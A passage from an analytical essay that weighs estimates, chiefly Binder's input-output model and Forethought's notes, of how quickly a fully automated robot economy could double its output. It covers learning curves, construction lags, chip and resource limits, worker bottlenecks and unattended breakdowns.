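We can test that with the same figures. If the whole $100,000 price covered wear on capital, doubling the robots and their factories in *T* years would cost $1,000,000 / *T* per existing robot, and each robot would earn $240,000 × *T* in that time. Earnings equal the cost at *T* = 2.0 years, in line with Forethought's judgement. But part of the price covers labour at the robot maker and its suppliers. If wear accounts for only a fifth of the price, the doubling time is 1.1 years.

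Forethought's other reason is that doubling in five months would require companies to build factories in weeks. This requirement seems too strict, since a company can start many factories at once. A system with a payback time of five months and a construction lag of a year would still double about every nine months.

After these two corrections, Forethought estimates a doubling time of one to two years. It then halves this, supposing that half the cost of making a robot is cognitive labour that AI could do almost for free. But in the first method, "very roughly half" was the share for all human labour, including manual work. Halving the time is therefore probably too optimistic, and one to two years is a better estimate for this method too.

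Valuing a robot's work at today's wages also overstates what extra robots would add, because a worker earns $40,000 with the help of buildings, machines and materials that somebody else has paid for. A million extra robots with no extra factories would add far less than a million times $240,000. The payback time of a robot shows how cheap labour could become, but industry can double only as fast as its buildings and other machines do. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

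Forethought's estimate of the first doubling times also varies within the note, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" in the appendix. The appendix cites the precedent of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have doubled about every two years. Those industries, like today's humanoid makers, bought their equipment from a much larger economy, so they are weak evidence about a system that has to make its own equipment.

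### The recipe of an economy

Manufacturing cannot keep doubling unless mines, power stations and roads expand too, and Forethought's ratio leaves these out. Binder includes them by using an input-output table, which records what every industry buys from every other. The column for cars, for example, lists how many cents' worth of steel, glass and electricity go into a dollar's worth of cars.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points. The newest detailed American tables describe 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

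From these data it is possible to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. John von Neumann also worked out how to find this rate. An invented economy with two industries shows how it works:

- A machine in a machine shop makes one new machine a year from 2 tons of metal.
- A machine in a smelter makes 4 tons of metal a year.
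- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy has 150 machines, 100 in shops and 50 in smelters. The smelters make 200 tons of metal a year, exactly what the shops need to make 100 machines. Fifteen machines wear out each year, so the economy gains 85, or 56.7% of the original 150. It can keep growing at this rate if it puts two new machines in shops for every one in a smelter. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.567 = 1.2 years.

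The economy grows more slowly with any other division of the machines. With 75 in each industry, the shops can make only 75 machines, and half the metal goes unused. After wear, the economy gains 60 machines, or 40%. With 120 in shops and 30 in smelters, there is metal for only 60 new machines, and the gain after wear falls to 30%. The von Neumann growth rate therefore requires a particular mix of industries.

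For any number of industries, the condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

where *x* is the list of what each industry produces in a year. *Ax* is the part that industries use up as inputs, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital needed to grow at the rate *g*. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of *g* for which the equation has a solution with every output above zero. In the example, each yearly machine of output requires 1.5 machines of capital (one in a shop and half of one in a smelter), so 1 = 1.5 × (0.1 + *g*), and *g* is again 0.567.

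### Binder's results

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) lists 398 industries instead of two. (Binder mentions 402 in a later article, but the calculation leaves out a few that the tables do not track as both an industry and a product.) Binder then adds an industry that makes robots and one that runs data centres, so that labour becomes something the economy produces.

In the main case, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces roughly four people, because it can work most of the 8,760 hours in a year and a person works about 2,000. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 people. The figure of 130 is very uncertain. It depends on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of how much computing would match a human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

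The table shows Binder's revised results from May 2026, with continuous growth rates.

| Use of existing equipment | Growth rate, free labour | Growth rate, main case | Doubling time, main case | Doubling time, robots and computing ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 a year | 0.56 a year | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity within today's shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
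| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the last two rows. The last row is only a theoretical limit, since equipment has to cool and cutting tools wear out. Unattended factories give some reason to expect growth closer to the third row, or slower, because long lines of machines stop often and nobody has yet shown that robots can restart them reliably.

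In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Even if robots and computing were free, growth at today's use of equipment would rise only from 0.56 to 0.61 a year, so it hardly matters whether a robot factory finishes a robot every half hour or every minute. The growth rate depends mostly on how much capital it takes to make buildings, machinery and metal.

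The price of robots also has fairly little effect on the result. According to Binder, humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and his tenfold case allows for a price of $300,000. It does not allow for robots that cost that much and also work at half a person's speed, as UBTECH's Walker S2 roughly did. For computing, a factor of ten covers only part of Carlsmith's range.

Binder repeated the calculation with less detailed data for 18 developed countries and found broadly similar rates, so the result does not seem to be specific to American industry.

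Binder gets faster growth than Forethought's uncorrected two years, even though he includes mines and power stations, which need a lot of capital. This is partly because of compounding, and probably also because his economy shifts towards industries such as construction that need little capital relative to their output, while Forethought uses the average for all manufacturing.

### Construction lags and consumption

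Binder finds that slow construction reduces growth, but not drastically. The lag in his model is the average time materials wait before they become useful. This is about half the construction time, because builders buy materials gradually and install the last ones just before the end. A factory that takes a year to build therefore has a lag of about six months. The table converts some of Binder's growth rates for day-and-night use into doubling times.

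| Equipment lag | No lag for buildings | Half-year lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| About 5 weeks | 0.9 years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.1 years | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Robot makers have recently taken about 16 to 20 months to get from announcing a factory to finishing it, which would mean a lag of half that, or eight to ten months. With that lag, Binder's model gives a doubling time of about 1.1 to 1.3 years. A two-year lag, which corresponds to four-year projects, raises the doubling time only to 1.4 to 1.5 years.

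In Part 3 of the series, Binder replaces the two general lags with separate ones for each industry and includes the time materials spend in transport and production. Growth is then 0.68 a year, almost the same as the 0.66 that Part 1 gives for lags of half a year for buildings and five weeks for equipment. In Part 3, Binder assumes that builders lose no time to permits and always match the fastest construction on record, so the lags could be longer in practice.

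People also consume part of what the economy makes. If they consumed half, the economy would double every 20 months, according to Binder. In Part 1, he applies several corrections to the case where equipment runs day and night. Costlier mining and energy reduce growth from 0.79 to 0.70 a year, lags then reduce it to 0.59, and a standard economic model of saving finally reduces it to 0.32, which doubles the economy every 2.2 years. With equipment used as much as it is today, the same corrections leave growth of 0.23 a year, a doubling every three years.

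Consumption slows growth more than anything else in that list and is also the hardest to predict. Binder argues that competing companies and countries would reinvest heavily, since any that did not would soon fall behind. FANUC, however, has reinvested little, because it could already make more robots than it could sell.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy is far from it. Machinery is 1.1% of American output, compared with 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to 6.7%.

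In the two-industry example, growth starts slowly. Of the economy's 1,000 machines, 820 make consumer goods and only 180 are in machine shops and smelters. Those 180 make 120 new machines a year. But 100 machines wear out each year, including 82 that make consumer goods, which the economy has to replace to keep living standards from falling. Replacing all 100 leaves 20 for growth, or 2% of the total.

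If all the extra machines go to shops and smelters, growth speeds up. The total doubles after 6.0 years, again after another 1.9 years, and a third time after another 1.5. The recipes and the wear stay the same throughout, so the slow start is due entirely to the initial mix of machines.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* applies this reasoning to 71 American industries. Binder imagines a planner who decides at each moment where new capital goes and must keep consumption from falling below its present level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the important industries. They are already large, so diverting energy from other uses adds little, and power stations and grids need a lot of capital.

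Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything needs energy. The table shows how many years after full automation utility output reaches each level, assuming no construction lag.

| Scenario | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's use of equipment | 4.1 years | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Paid-for robots and computing, today's use | 4.3 years | 6.2 | 7.7 |
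| Paid-for robots and computing, day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With an average lag of roughly four to six months, the first doubling in the day-and-night scenario takes about four years instead of 2.4. If investment is also limited to half of GDP (the yearly value of everything the country produces), then with a half-year lag the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Binder does not give a result with lags for today's use of equipment, but the first doubling would have to take longer than 4.3 years.

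Forethought expects the early stage to go faster because people could convert existing factories to make robots. Binder tested a version of this by letting his planner dismantle existing capital and reuse it. This would save a few months at most, even if nothing were lost in the process. Most capital is already used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories.

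Binder also gives a much simpler model, in which investors put part of GDP into a separate automated industry every year and that industry reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. Investing far less delays the doubling by only about seven years because growth is exponential once the automated industry can supply itself.

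The number of robots in the 71-industry model passes 20 million around the fourth year. Reaching that total from the roughly 70,000 humanoids expected for 2025 and 2026 together would take just over eight doublings in four years, or one every six months. Humanoid output has recently grown about that fast, and the rate is at the fast end of what Denain and Rivière consider plausible in a surge. The model's early robot production is therefore possible but demanding.

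### What the estimates take for granted

Both estimates assume that machines can already do every necessary job in mines, steelworks, building sites and factories, so neither is evidence that full automation is possible. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about his series. A reader who reposted it objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". Binder would probably accept much of this. He writes that predictions of slow growth amount to predictions that full automation will not happen, and that these may be right.

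Binder may also overestimate growth because he measures capital at its net value, which falls as buildings and machines age. A 15-year-old lathe may have lost most of its value but still cut nearly as many parts as when it was new, and adding a second lathe means building a new one at full cost. If new capital cost one and a half times the net value of industries' existing capital, the growth rate would fall by a third, and the doubling time at today's use of equipment would rise from 1.2 to 1.9 years. The correction should be smaller if old machines produce less than new ones.

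Even 398 industries are few compared with the millions of products in an economy. The model groups reducers with other machinery, so it does not capture the possibility that robot makers might run out of reducers long before machinery in general becomes scarce. Such shortages would mostly affect the first few years, since the makers of a scarce part can also expand. They could slow the transition a good deal without changing the economy's eventual growth rate.

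On the other hand, both estimates describe factories designed for people. An economy without workers would not need canteens, car parks or most offices. Binder therefore considers his result conservative if full automation happens.

### Why many economists expect modest growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, according to Binder. He cites the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, whose widely quoted analysis estimates that AI will add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that the analysis in effect assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for the whole decade. If so, Acemoglu's forecast for limited AI does not conflict with the calculation for AI that can do everything.

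But economists also argue that even with very capable AI, the work machines cannot do could limit growth. Machines have taken over most farm work and much factory work, yet output per person in the United States has grown by only about 2% a year over the long run. As machines made some things cheap, people moved to work that machines could not do, and that work came to limit growth.

Output can keep growing at the von Neumann rate only if machines do all the work. Suppose machines take over half of all working hours at no cost and everybody moves to the remaining half. Output can double once, but further growth requires more people. If machines take over 80% of the hours, output can rise fivefold before reaching the same limit, and with 95% it can rise 20-fold. Even AI that automates nearly all work could therefore fail to produce the growth that Binder calculates.

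Binder uses the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. That much growth would already transform the world, and he expects that somebody would have automated the remaining tasks by then.

His reply is strong if people can move freely to the remaining work, but that is doubtful for jobs that take years to learn, such as running a furnace or finding out why a batch of gears fails inspection. If only a quarter of the people whose jobs disappeared could learn the remaining ones, output could rise less than sixfold instead of 20-fold. AI might train people faster or guide them through the work step by step, but nobody has shown that it can do either on the scale required.

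The automated share could also be much lower than 95%. Even FANUC had automated only about 80% of its robot assembly in 2017, and assembly is just one step. The share also depends on how much human work goes into making bearings, building factories and repairing robots.

So far, the economy as a whole shows little sign of becoming less dependent on workers. *Explosive growth from substitution* compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when new technology made farmland less important. Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, and labour has far more varied uses than farmland, so the economy could still need people in many places, including the supply chain for AI. This is reasonable evidence about the present, but it does not rule out a rapid change once robots can do most manual work.

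Factors other than labour may also hold growth back. *Explosive growth from AI automation* warns against high confidence in explosive growth, partly because the models are applied to conditions in which nobody has tested them. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a web version of the same review, adds that new bottlenecks could appear soon after AI replaces workers. Binder's calculation includes construction time and the cost of mining, but it leaves out planning disputes, strikes and investors' doubts about finding customers.

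These are good reasons to expect the first years of an industrial explosion to be slower than in Binder's model, but weaker reasons to expect growth of only a few percent a year if machines can do all the work. The economists Trammell and Korinek agree with Binder about that case, concluding that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if research were not automated. The main disagreement is over whether full automation is likely, and how soon.

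Part of the remaining disagreement is about measurement. Binder calculates physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change so much. If machine-made goods account for a fifth of spending, doubling their output in a year adds about 20% to GDP. If they then become so cheap that they account for only 2% of spending, the next doubling adds about 2%, and the rest of GDP consists of things such as childcare and live music, which may grow slowly. GDP could therefore grow modestly during a boom in physical production if most of the new goods went to consumers. But if their owners used most of them to build new factories, as both estimates require for the fastest growth, investment would become a large part of GDP and the boom would be easy to see in the statistics.

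## What would make replication much faster or slower?

The estimates of about one doubling a year assume that factories keep using today's methods. Better methods could make growth much faster, and Forethought thinks the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Growth could also be much slower if trained people, chips or energy ran short, or if machines broke down with nobody there to repair them.

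### Learning curves

A learning curve relates the cost of a product to the total number ever made. In many industries, cost falls by a similar percentage each time this total doubles, as makers improve the design and waste less material. If halving the cost takes *n* doublings, then

cost after *d* doublings = starting cost × 2^(−*d*/*n*).

With *n* = 3, each doubling lowers the cost by 21%.

Forethought reasons that if robots cost half as much to make, the same number of robots could build new ones twice as fast, so their growth rate would double. It expects the growth rate to double in this way after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. It bases this estimate mainly on other industries because it found no trustworthy learning curve for robots.

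| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Farming | 2–10 |

The investment firm ARK Invest does not publish the raw data behind its figure. The figures for chips, farming and the whole economy relate cost to cumulative research spending rather than to the number of units made, so they apply to robots only if research grows in step with production.

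The speed of replication depends heavily on *n*. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one gets shorter as the cost falls, ten doublings take 5.8 years with *n* = 5, 4.4 years with *n* = 3 and 2.0 years with *n* = 1. Without learning, they take ten years.

Price and output data allow rough checks of Forethought's range. The bank Goldman Sachs estimated that the cost of robots had recently fallen by 40% a year, after forecasting a fall of 15 to 20% a year. Output of humanoids doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025. If their cost also fell by 40% a year, it halved after 2.7 doublings of output. At the forecast rate, halving the cost would have taken six to nine doublings.

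Chinese four-legged robots are priced over 90% below those of Boston Dynamics, which is more than three halvings, and yearly output doubled about 3.6 times from 2022 to 2025. This suggests that the price halves roughly once per doubling of output, though the comparison is between two groups of makers rather than of one product over time. Lower wages, lower profits and simpler designs could explain much of the gap.

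For industrial arms, the best evidence comes from FANUC's cabinet factory, where capacity per building rose about 5% a year. FANUC's total robot output doubled in about six years, from 2017 to 2023. If the cost of a cabinet fell as fast as capacity per building rose, it would halve with every 2.3 doublings of robot output. One to five doublings is a reasonable range for halving the cost of a robot, although none of these checks is precise.

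It is much less reasonable as a range for the growth rate, because robots are a small part of what an automated economy has to build. In Binder's model, even free robots barely speed up growth. For growth to double, buildings, machinery and metals would have to become cheaper too. Forethought acknowledges that growth could stall because some other kind of capital has a worse learning curve, but leaves this out of its calculation.

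Construction lags weaken the effect further. With a payback time of one year and a construction lag of one year, capital doubles in 1.2 years. If its cost then halves five times, the payback time falls to 11 days, but the doubling time is still more than three months unless construction also gets faster.

Forethought extrapolates its learning curves from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. The doubling time at that point is a few days in its cautious case, a few hours in its middle case and less than a second in its aggressive case. The aggressive result is a good reason to doubt that such curves continue that far. Some improvements also have physical limits. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, so they can halve their energy use about once more.

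### Cheaper methods that already exist

Growth could speed up without any new inventions. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of four to eight months for an economy that chooses its production methods to suit cheap machine labour. Companies today buy labour-saving equipment that lasts for decades because wages are high and interest rates are low. Neither would be true in a robot economy that doubled every year.

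Binder starts from a doubling time of about 12 months, including construction lags. Removing what companies need only because they employ people, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments, shortens this to 9.5 months. He is more confident about this step than about the others, and it seems hard to dispute if automation is complete.

The other steps are better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and more use of labour in place of equipment. Together they bring the doubling time to about six months. If the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment, because the economy will grow a billion-fold over the machine's life and the machine will be a negligible part of it long before it wears out. But the size of the saving is very uncertain. Binder's upper figures come from an AI model's estimates of how far engineers could cut the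 cost of each type of equipment, not from measurements.

The maximum growth rate Binder calculates from American data has more than halved since 1947, because factories replaced workers with expensive machines. He also runs his model with a choice of methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 goods. With only the goods that are easiest to compare, and without offices and the like, the modelled economy doubles in 7.4 months. With all 97 goods, better management and short-lived equipment, it doubles in less than five months.

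For the goods that are easiest to compare, Binder compares old and new methods by counting tons or kilowatt-hours, without adjusting for quality. This matters for robots because a ton of steel from a 1947 mill might do for a factory roof but crack in the flexible cup of a strain-wave reducer. It probably reduces the gain from old methods without eliminating it, since an automated economy could use them for bulk materials and use new methods for precision parts.

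### Fruit flies, rats and small machines

Forethought bases its guess about the maximum replication speed on living things. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days, since a female lays up to 100 eggs a day and the young become adults in about a week. Rats, which are stronger and smarter, take about six weeks to double.

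These animals prove that the laws of physics allow a complex machine with senses, muscles and a brain to copy itself within weeks. Faster replication may also be possible, because evolution did not select for the fastest possible design.

Animals are much weaker evidence about an industry, because they start from very advanced parts. A fly eats sugars, proteins and vitamins that other organisms have already made from simpler materials, much as von Neumann's machine picks finished parts out of a sea. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better example because it grows from water, carbon dioxide, minerals and sunlight. It can still double in a few days.

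But duckweed makes only more duckweed, which is mostly water and carbon compounds that its cells assemble at pond temperature. Robots need steel, which requires furnaces, and advanced chips, which each spend about 90 days in production, long enough for a rat population to double twice. The 90 days don't set a minimum doubling time, because a factory can process many chips at once, but rats don't have to wait for any comparable part. Living things could matter more if engineers learned to grow useful machines, though that would be a new technology rather than a faster version of today's factories.

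Small organisms reproduce quickly partly because they have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material faster. An engineer who commented on Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applied a similar argument to machine shops. He estimated that most industrial processes run five times as fast if everything is a fifth of the size, and that a miniature economy could double in about five weeks. It could build full-sized machines once it had grown large enough.

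He notes that ovens, heat flow and electric motors do not follow this rule. Precision is also a difficulty, because if a gear is a fifth of the size, its errors must be a fifth as large for it to fit equally well, and reducer makers already work to micrometres. The idea is worth testing, but nobody has built a miniature machine shop that makes all its own tools.

### One task in twenty

According to Binder, output could grow 20-fold even if people still had to do one task in 20. That assumes all the workers freed from the other 19 tasks move to the remaining one. More generally,

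maximum output = today's output × (1 + 19*m*),

where *m* is the share of the freed workers who actually move to the remaining task. Only *m* = 1 gives 20.

A freed worker counts toward *m* only if they are able to learn the task, willing to do it and in the right place. If half can learn it, half of those accept the job, and half of those live near enough or can move, then *m* is one eighth and output can grow only 3.4-fold, which is less than two doublings.

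Forethought is optimistic that office workers could learn manual jobs. It imagines workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI tells them what to do, and it thinks office workers who switched could double the number of manual workers. Many might refuse, especially if they had savings or a generous state income. Location could be an even bigger problem. If the remaining jobs were in Chinese reducer plants, unemployed accountants in Ohio could do little to help without large-scale migration.

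Training time can limit growth long before the supply of people does. If a task takes two years to learn and each skilled worker can teach one other person at a time, the skilled workforce doubles every two years. Output that depends on these workers can't double any faster, no matter how many people are looking for work.

Changing what the economy makes also uses up part of the reserve. If the task that still needs people is in machine building, shifting to Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries raises demand for those workers more than 15-fold before the economy as a whole has grown.

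Binder expects somebody to automate the last tasks before they limit growth. The incentive would be huge, since a few workers would be holding back the whole economy. But the last tasks would presumably be the hardest to automate. People repaired faults in the unmanned factories of 1981, and they still do today. The one-in-twenty argument makes a few doublings plausible even if people still do some of the work, but it does not show that each would take only a year.

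### Would chip plants hold everything back?

Robots need chips for control, and chip plants are among the slowest factories to build and bring into full production. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by someone who has spent more than three years deploying AI in such plants, predicts that over the next two to three years AI will raise the growth in output of the most advanced chips only slightly, from 14% a year to about 17 to 18%. That would shorten the doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four. The author calls this estimate a guess and is less sure about what very capable AI could do than about how chip plants work.

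Binder disagreed in a forum discussion, where he posts as djbinder. He argues that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy can make up for long lead times by building more chip plants in advance. For example, if the economy doubles every year and chip plants have a three-year lead time, their owners have to build for eight times the present demand. If chip plants would otherwise be 1% of all capital, this raises the total capital needed by 7% and slows growth by a similar percentage.

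This works only if somebody can build eight times as many plants at once. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify a shortage of trained people as the limit. They find a large expansion plausible but consider it unlikely that manufacturing capacity will allow more than 10^36 calculations in total by 2034. That ceiling itself would hardly affect robots. If a robot needs 10^15 calculations a second, the estimate Binder uses for a human brain, a billion robots running nonstop for ten years would use about 0.03% of that total.

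The shortage of trained people is the more important finding for robots. This limit would loosen if AI could replace chip engineers. Otherwise, chip making would be one of the tasks that still need people, and it takes years to learn.

Slow growth in chip output would take years to limit replication, because robot makers could first outbid other buyers. Suppose they start with 1% of the world's chips and double their use every year, while chip output grows by 17% a year. They would be using the entire supply in eight to nine years. From then on, the number of robots could grow only as fast as chip output, unless engineers found ways to use fewer chips per robot.

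Binder seems right that chips need not prevent the first few doublings. He admits, though, that he has not studied the question in detail, and that a shortage could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his model. He also accepts that growth could be much slower if AI needs 1,000 times as much computing as a brain, but he expects falling costs to solve that soon.

### Ore, oil and electricity

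Running out of metal is a fairly small problem. Binder estimates that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so tripling its cost would raise total costs by about 2%. Iron, the main metal in a fast-growing economy, is plentiful.

Copper would be harder to supply. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the amount in buildings and machines would require mining about as much as has been mined in all of history. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with 0.15% copper, which would take about 3.3 times as much equipment per ton of metal. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is locked inside other minerals, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though cables and motors would be somewhat bulkier.

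Oil is the only resource he expects to run seriously short. The world has already used about half of its recoverable oil, and roughly 1.5 trillion barrels remain. Doubling the world's capital would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and reaching five times today's capital would take more than all the remaining oil. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning that much would greatly damage the climate.

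The alternative is to run industry on electricity from solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. These need more capital than fossil fuels do, and at today's costs Binder puts the doubling time closer to two years than one. Storage could lengthen it further, because he agrees that the four hours of batteries in an early version of the solar case are too little for a reliable supply.

He has also worked out how fast solar power could grow with better technology. Today's panels are heavy because they have to last about 25 years. His design is a thin plastic sheet that lasts one year and absorbs light with perovskite, a material that engineers can apply in very thin layers. With cheap iron batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to produce as much energy as its materials required. When he includes delays and the energy needed to build the factories,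 the power supply could double in about 16 days.

That limit applies only to power, and it is optimistic because no company makes the two-layer perovskite cells on a large scale and tests of the battery's catalyst have lasted only hundreds of hours. Other industries would also hold the economy back. In his model of today's technology without offices or construction lags, making all energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Better solar panels could therefore remove the slowdown from giving up oil, but they could not by themselves make industry double in weeks.

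### Laws and investment

Governments could also slow growth on purpose. Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, because builders could move to a more permissive state or country and the profits would be enormous. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reviews nine objections to very fast growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it leaves the strength of regulation an open question.

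Slow permitting would lengthen the doubling time, because every new mine, power line and factory would have to wait for a permit. A late start would not change the doubling time once growth began. A single factory can move abroad more easily than an industry that depends on particular mines and ports.

The speed of replication also depends on how much people choose to invest. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first doubling of energy output takes 3.8 years if people invest at most 30% of GDP and new plants start work immediately. If there is a one-year lag before new plants start work, it takes 6.7 years, even with machines running day and night.

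### Breakdowns with nobody there

A self-replicating industry would have to run for years without human repairs, much longer than today's factories and robots run unattended. FANUC's machining factories run through weekends, or about 60 hours. When Kim and colleagues tested their cable-soldering robot in a motor factory, people had to correct something about once an hour.

Repair time affects growth as much as the time between faults does. If a machine runs for *M* hours on average before it stops and a repair takes *R* hours, it works for a fraction *M* / (*M* + *R*) of the time. The table shows how a doubling time of one year changes if all equipment stops this often.

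| Average time between faults | 5-minute repair | 1-hour repair | 12-hour repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 years | 2.0 years | 13 years |
| 60 hours | 1.0 year | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |

Most of the problem would therefore disappear if robots could repair machines as quickly as technicians do, even if faults remained common. Until robots can do that, the third column is more realistic for a factory whose staff go home at night, and an industry with no people would eventually stop.

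Ordinary wear matters less. Binder assumes machines lose value at the same yearly rate however hard they work. If they wore out in proportion to use, he estimates growth with day-and-night operation would fall by about 2.5 percentage points, from 79% to 76.5% a year. Even if the machines ran every hour of the year, growth would fall by only about nine points.

Undetected errors could be worse, because the faulty product becomes part of the next factory. In the motor trial, a person found two badly inserted cables that the robot had missed. If the cables were in two different motors out of the 108, and nobody had checked them, a humanoid with 28 such motors in its body would have a 41% chance of containing at least one bad motor. An automatic test could catch most of the faulty robots before they left the factory, but a machine would then have to find the bad motor and replace it.

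Errors can also pass from one generation of machines to the next. A lathe with a worn guide cuts slightly inaccurate parts, and a new lathe built from them may cut worse ones. Factories prevent this by measuring parts against gauges that laboratories have calibrated. A system without people would need those gauges and laboratories too, and would have to copy them along with everything else.
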